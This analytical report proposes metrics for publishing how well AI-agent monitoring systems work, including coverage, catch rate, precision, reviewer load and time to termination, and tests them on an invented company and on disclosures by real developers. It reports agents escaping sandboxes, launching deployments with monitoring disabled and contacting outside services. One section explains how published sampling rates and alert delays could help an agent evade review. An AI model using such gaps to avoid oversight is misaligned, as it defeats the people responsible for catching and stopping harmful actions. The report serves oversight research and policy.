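Uptime measured by time can differ greatly from uptime measured by agent actions. A monitor that is off for one hour a day is up 96% of the time. If agents take 30% of their actions in that hour, the monitor covers only 70% of their actions.

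Checking overrides takes a lot of reading when real cases are rare. If the invented company's reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of real alerts, only about one dismissed alert in 560 is real. Planted alarms are much faster. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the escalation rate from 90% to 70%, the company would need about 62 planted alarms in each of the two periods it compares, or about a week per period at ten a day.

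Planted alarms may also keep reviewers attentive. Ten a day would raise the share of alerts that deserve a response from 0.9% to 5.6%, and people who match their response rate to that share would open more alerts. This would add about two and a half hours of reviewing a day. Staff might also assume a real alert is a test. Testers can reduce that risk by expecting the same response to both and revealing which alerts were tests only afterwards.

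### Reducing the pressure to disable a monitor

Removing false alarms at their source avoids the conflict. The Joint Commission recommends adjusting alarm limits to individual patients and replacing worn sensors. Similarly, people running an agent monitor can set separate thresholds for each kind of work and fix the inputs that cause false alarms. Each extra threshold needs its own tests, though, and one set for hacking evaluations might miss a real attack among them.

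Severity levels let a developer page people only for the most dangerous behaviour. But staff may start ignoring all lower-level alarms, so planted alarms should include cases that the monitor rates as minor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes plans for tiered responses, up to fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown avoids waiting for a human decision, but it also means that every false alarm at that level stops work.

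Waiting briefly before alerting can remove many short-lived alarms. In a neonatal unit in Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have suppressed nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed every genuine alarm. An agent working at the pace Modgil measured would take about 20 actions in that time. A delay therefore suits signals that should persist if they are real, such as a rising error count, but not a single command that deletes a database.

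Grouping related alerts cuts interruptions at the risk of hiding an unrelated attack in the group. Permission systems can do something similar by asking about larger units of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this:

- Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one, but the user has to foresee what the steps will do.
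- "Always allow" ends the prompts and silently widens what the agent can do.
- Automatic approval inside a sandbox keeps the agent contained only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.
- Screening actions by risk promises few prompts and high security, but the paper reports no adoption in production. Claude Code's auto mode seems close to it.

Permanent approvals are safer if they are narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, while the ordinary version allowed unrestricted use of the tool. Participants chose "Always Allow" more often in the limited system, but this never granted unlimited access. Agents can still cause problems within a narrow boundary. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than the user had asked.

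Training can help a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. They still silenced, delayed responding to, neglected or deactivated more than half of the alarms without investigating the cause.

A company can address the split incentives by requiring a second person to approve any muting or shutdown of a monitor. The approver should come from a team that would be held responsible for the harm, because a colleague with the same deadline has the same reason to want the monitor off. Waiting for approval would cause delays when a broken monitor is blocking urgent work, so the company could allow an immediate mute that expires after an hour and require approval only to extend it. Approvers may also start agreeing to every request, so the company should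 record how often they refuse and how many mutes they renew.

The company can also change who pays for false alarms. If a central budget covered the computing and staff time lost to false pauses, the team in the earlier example would again pay $25 per alert for a benefit of $45, and would have no reason to switch the monitor off. This would add little expense, because the company already bears that $560. Teams might then take less care to avoid triggering alerts, but the company could charge them for repeated false alarms that they could easily have prevented.

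## What a developer or outside tester should publish

A developer can truthfully publish a 90% catch rate while its monitoring system stops only 41% of harmful attempts. Readers can see this gap only if the developer also publishes what happens before and after the monitor reads a transcript. The ten items below cover every step. The planted tests in the table are imitation attacks run live, because only that kind of test exercises all the steps.

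| Item | Definition and unit | Denominator | Period | Uncertainty to state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by type of use | Transcripts a monitor reads in full (%) | All transcripts of that type, counted from billing or launch logs | Quarter | Activity that the logs can't assign to a type |
| Catch rate at a stated false-positive rate | Harmful tests flagged (%) and harmless transcripts flagged at the same threshold (%) | Harmful tests the monitor read; harmless transcripts it read | Since the monitor last changed | 95% confidence interval; number of distinct kinds of attack |
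| Tests that reach a person and tests escalated | Two separate shares (%) | All planted tests | Quarter | 95% confidence interval |
| Time to alert | Median and 95th percentile from first anomalous action to alert (minutes and agent actions) | All planted tests, including misses | Quarter | Confidence interval; how long each test ran |
| Time to termination | Median and 95th percentile from alert to verified termination (minutes) | All planted tests that produced an alert | Quarter | Confidence interval; workloads still running |
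| Share never detected | Tests with no alert by a fixed deadline (%) | All planted tests | Quarter | 95% confidence interval |
| Interception rate | Tests stopped before the harm would have occurred (%) | All planted tests, monitored or not | Quarter | 95% confidence interval |
| Precision | Flags that reviewers confirm as real (%) | All flags on real work, or a random sample | Quarter | Confidence interval; reviewers' own error rate |
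| Reviewer load | Alerts per reviewer-hour, with mean review time | Hours that reviewers were on duty | Quarter and busiest hour | Time spent on other duties |
| Hours the monitor was off | Hours, and agent actions taken during them (%) | All hours and all agent actions | Quarter | Outages whose start nobody recorded |

Real incidents are usually too few for percentiles, so a developer should list them individually with the same timestamps.

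### A specimen report

The invented company's monitor reads 200,000 transcripts a day, and three reviewers are on duty at all times. Suppose the company runs 200 planted tests over a 90-day quarter, divided among its types of work in proportion to each type's traffic, and follows each test for 24 hours. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Result | What readers might wrongly conclude without it |
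|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% overall: 98% of coding, 72% of training and evaluation, 40% of hacking tests | The company watches hacking tests as closely as coding |
| Catch rate | 171 of 190 tests read, or 90% (85–94%), at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Coverage gaps caused most of the misses |
| Tests reaching a person | 171 of 200, or 85.5% (80–90%) | Automatic filters may have discarded many of the flags |
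| Tests escalated | 137 of 200, or 68.5% (62–75%) | Reviewers act on every real alert |
| Time to alert | Median 25 minutes, 95th percentile over 24 hours | Slow responders caused every late shutdown |
| Time to termination | Median 40 minutes, 95th percentile over 24 hours | The agent stops as soon as the alert arrives |
| Never detected | 29 of 200, or 14.5% (10–20%) | The long 95th percentile reflects slow alerts, not missing ones |
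| Interception rate | 82 of 200, or 41% (34–48%) | The system stops nearly all the attacks it flags |
| Precision | 130 of 18,162 flags, or 0.7% (0.6–0.8%) | Nearly all flags are real, because the false-positive rate is only 0.1% |
| Reviewer load | 2.8 alerts per reviewer-hour at 15 minutes each; 40 alerts in the busiest hour | The same team could watch twice as many agents |
| Hours off | 12 hours, with 2% of agent actions | The unread activity is spread evenly over the quarter |

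Neither 95th percentile can be given in minutes, because well over 5% of the tests never produced an alert and a fifth of the alerts never led to a shutdown. If the company left out the 29 undetected tests, it could publish a 95th percentile for time to alert of perhaps 70 minutes, and readers would wrongly think the system almost always raises an alert within that time.

Readers also need some items to correct or interpret others. The reviewers wrongly dismissed 34 of the 171 planted tests they saw, or 20%. If they wrongly dismiss real cases at the same rate, the 130 they confirmed imply about 162 real ones, and the true precision is 0.9% rather than 0.7%. Similarly, 95% coverage could mean that the monitor skips one transcript in 20 at random or that it was off for four and a half days, and an agent could do far more in the second case.

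The specimen has too few planted tests in hacking tests, the company's most dangerous work, where coverage is 40%. Hacking tests make up about 1% of the traffic, so only about two of the 200 planted tests took place there. If the later steps work as well there as elsewhere, the interception rate for this work is about 17%. A better design would run perhaps 50 planted tests in that category and weight the results when calculating the overall rate.

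### What existing proposals leave out

GovAI recommends that companies report four figures: the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of simulated attacks that the pipeline sends to human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends, as a condition on these figures, that the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

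METR's method for testing a monitoring system has four steps: checking coverage, looking for weaknesses in the monitor, trying to evade the monitor, and trying to evade the human reviewers. This is a search for flaws, so its main result is a list of things to fix. It can prove that a gap exists, but it cannot measure how often agents would get through it.

Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments gives outside evaluators three things to assess in a developer's monitoring: coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review. It lists the evidence to request for each, such as the rules that send traffic to stronger or weaker monitors and the filters that discard flags. It is the only one of these proposals that includes checking false-positive rates.

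The newest proposal, from Pistillo and colleagues in November 2026, has two measures. The first is the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. The second is the total time from an agent's action to a person's fix, split into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix. They also want companies to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve without a person, so that automated closures would not make the human figures look better than they are.

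| | GovAI | METR | Charnock and colleagues | Pistillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, by deployment type | Searches for gaps | Yes | Part of one overall miss rate |
| Catch rate | Yes, after filtering | Searches for weaknesses | Yes | Part of the overall miss rate |
| False positives | No | No | Yes | No |
| Human review | Yes | Searches for ways past reviewers | Yes | Part of the overall miss rate |
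| Time to alert | Yes | No | Speed of review | Yes |
| Termination | No | No | No | Time to a fix |
| Staffing | No | No | No | No |

Omitting false positives is the most serious gap, because a monitor that flags everything would score perfectly on most of the other measures until its reviewers were overwhelmed. Pistillo and colleagues' approach would detect this indirectly, since they treat longer review times as a sign of strain on the review team. They calculate that at Anthropic's current pace of about 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take years to clear. That works out to about two years, although staff would surely work faster in an emergency.

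None of the four requires a verified end to the workload. A fix comes close, but a company could count a run as fixed when someone issued the stop order. Another recent proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), lists six claims for outside evaluators to test, including that monitors cover every internal deployment and would detect a rogue one. It deliberately excludes sandboxes and blocking, so a system could satisfy these claims by detecting an attack it couldn't stop.

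### What the developers publish

The table shows which items the three companies had made public by November 2026, judging by research and press accounts of their reports.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by type of use | Types of use covered; a percentage only for coding | Sampling rates for several types of traffic | None known |
| Catch rate at a stated false-positive rate | Replay results, but no rate | Above 80% on simulated attacks; share of transcripts flagged | None known |
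| Tests reaching a person and escalated | No | No | None known |
| Time to alert | Single incidents and a target | Only that review usually happens within a week | None known |
| Time to termination | Single incidents | No | None known |
| Share never detected | No | No | None known |
| Interception rate | No | No | None known |
| Precision | No | No | None known |
| Reviewer load | Share of coding runs escalated | Transcripts reviewed per week | None known |
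| Hours off | Individual cases, no total | Individual cases, no total | None known |

GovAI knew of no company other than OpenAI and Anthropic that had published anything about offline monitoring. Google DeepMind released a roadmap for controlling AI agents in June 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues cite it but report no figures from it. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Google DeepMind's tests of its models, but these tests measure how a model behaves, not whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

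Anthropic's coverage figures are the most detailed. According to its August 2026 risk report, one monitor reads 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the remainder. Another monitor, which sees only the agent's output, reads all the extended reasoning from common agent tools. The 25% can't be compared directly with a share of transcripts, because one transcript can contain many calls. If calls are sampled independently and an agent makes ten high-impact calls, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one, and that call's prompt may include the earlier steps. But if the tenth call does the damage, the monitor still has only a 25% chance of reading it.

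Leaving out one of the times can mislead readers about how long an incident lasted. When an OpenAI agent queried an outside chatbot on 20 September, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Pistillo and colleagues also quote OpenAI's statement that the run "was killed 2.5 hours later". The response therefore took about ten times as long as the detection, but a reader who saw only the first two figures would think the whole episode lasted 18 minutes.

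In October, OpenAI also published the result of replaying the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the alert came about 31 hours before the agents first obtained internal data, it came roughly 45 hours after they had regained internet access on 8 July. OpenAI may have measured from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, which would fit both of its figures. The alert would have been useful either way, but OpenAI should state which event it measured from, because the detection delay is either 30 minutes or nearly two days depending on that choice. Business Today doesn't give the number of false alerts in the same replay.

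Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the total time its monitors were off. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring". In a related failure, Anthropic's classifiers for detecting people misusing its models did not run from May 2025 to April 2026, or roughly 8,000 hours, on the platforms where contractors rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so the company had to go back to the raw transcripts to find what it had missed. A count of hours off should therefore come from a system that keeps running when the monitor does not.

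### Checks that need internal access

An outside tester can check the arithmetic in a published report but needs the raw logs to check whether the denominators are complete. The tester can draw a random sample of runs from the system that launches workloads and look for a monitoring record of each one. The original timestamps also show whether staff opened an alert before closing it and whether anything was still running after the recorded shutdown.

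Discarded flags are equally hard to assess from outside. If a tester read a random 300 of the nearly 100,000 flags that Anthropic's filters discard each week and found no real case, up to 1% of the discards could still be real, or about 1,000 a week. Reading 3,000 and finding none would lower that limit to about 100 a week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends reviewing a sample of the cases the monitor never flagged. Unflagged cases are much more numerous and less likely to be real, so the discards are the better place to start.

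The most informative check is an unannounced drill that runs from a planted action to the verified end of the workload. The tester records the same timestamps as for a real incident. Fifty drills would measure an interception rate near 41% to within about 14 percentage points, and 200 drills to within about 7. The tester needs to run enough drills at night and at weekends to report those results separately.

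Other industries already test people this way. Pistillo and colleagues cite US airport security, where the authorities project fake images of weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories, which face sanctions unless they process samples whose results only the tester knows. They found no published test of the people who review flags at AI developers. They caution that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A tester can check for this by comparing how quickly staff open drill alerts and ordinary alerts of the same severity. If staff consistently open the drill alerts faster, they have probably learned to recognise them.

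Outside evaluators do not yet seem to have the access such drills would require. During METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring, staff accompanied the two researchers on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms do not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

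OpenAI's limits on outside assessors' access to employees and internal messages would make it harder to learn how staff treat alerts. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessing organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

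More access would not help much if the findings had no consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them in public. The reporting table would suit this approach because a drill can refute a claim like "we intercept at least 40% of planted attacks" but not one like "we have robust monitoring."

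### Does disclosure help an agent evade the monitor?

Publishing details of a monitoring system can help an agent evade it. An agent that knew its company read 25% of one kind of traffic and 0.02% of another would know which to use to avoid review. Even from a median time to alert, an agent could estimate how long it has before an alert. A developer therefore has a good reason to withhold exact sampling rules, unfixed flaws and the times when few reviewers are on duty.

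That is a reason to give different readers different levels of detail, rather than to publish nothing. The public can have precision and the overall interception rate, which reveal little about where the gaps are. The developer could publish coverage by type of use in broad bands and give the exact figures to an outside tester. Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of its public pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, but METR saw the full text and gave its opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate.

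The OpenAI review had weaker terms. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The statement about redactions matters most because it lets readers trust a summary without seeing details that would help an agent.

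### Targets that staff can game

Once a figure becomes a target, staff can often improve it without improving the system. Suppose the invented company rewards reviewers for closing alerts within 15 minutes, and they dismiss any alert they haven't settled by then. In the queueing model used for staffing, 37% of reviews take longer than 15 minutes, so reviewers would dismiss those alerts unsettled. The mean review time would fall from 15 minutes to 9.5, the queue would shrink and the response times would look excellent.

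If real alerts took as long to settle as false ones, the escalation rate would fall from 80% to 51% and the interception rate from 41% to about 26%. The actual drops would probably be larger, since real alerts tend to take longer to settle.

Publishing the items together makes the results much harder to game. Planted tests reveal the alerts that staff dismissed too soon, and a company that raised the alert threshold to improve its precision would see its catch rate fall. The interception rate is the hardest to game because it covers every step, provided that the people running the monitor don't choose the tests. A developer could still tune its monitor to familiar attacks, so the tester should keep some kinds of attack secret and replace them after use.

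### Figures that go out of date

Monitoring can change before a report on it comes out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only through 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. METR and Redwood Research's findings about OpenAI's monitoring were three months out of date when they appeared on 22 October.

A catch rate can also become outdated when the monitored model changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. A monitor that depends on reading a model's written reasoning might therefore catch less of Astra's misconduct than tests on GPT-5.6 suggested.

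Each figure should therefore be published with the dates it covers, the version of the monitor and the models it watched. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Between reports, a developer could rerun a set of planted tests whenever it changes the monitor or introduces a new model. It would need about 200 tests on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, so a handful of tests after each update would reveal only the worst failures. Old figures can still help show a trend if later ones are measured the same way.

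### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 are among the rules that come closest to requiring these figures. SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. These developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

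Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. They also share safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office.

None of these provisions, as Charnock and colleagues describe them, specifies a catch rate, a false-positive rate, a response time or a staffing figure. The EU provision covers evaluations of models, and a model can pass those while the system that monitors it fails. The Illinois audit could cover the monitoring figures if a developer promised in its framework to measure them, but a vaguer framework would give the auditor less to check. Pistillo and colleagues similarly find that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require specific information about how far companies have handed work and its review to AI agents.

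A November 2026 report by California's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting of how much AI research the agents carry out themselves. That would show how much activity needs monitoring, but not how well the monitoring works. The ten items would fit naturally in the quarterly summary under SB 53, which already covers internal use and recurs at a suitable interval. However, the current provision does not require the summary to include any of them.
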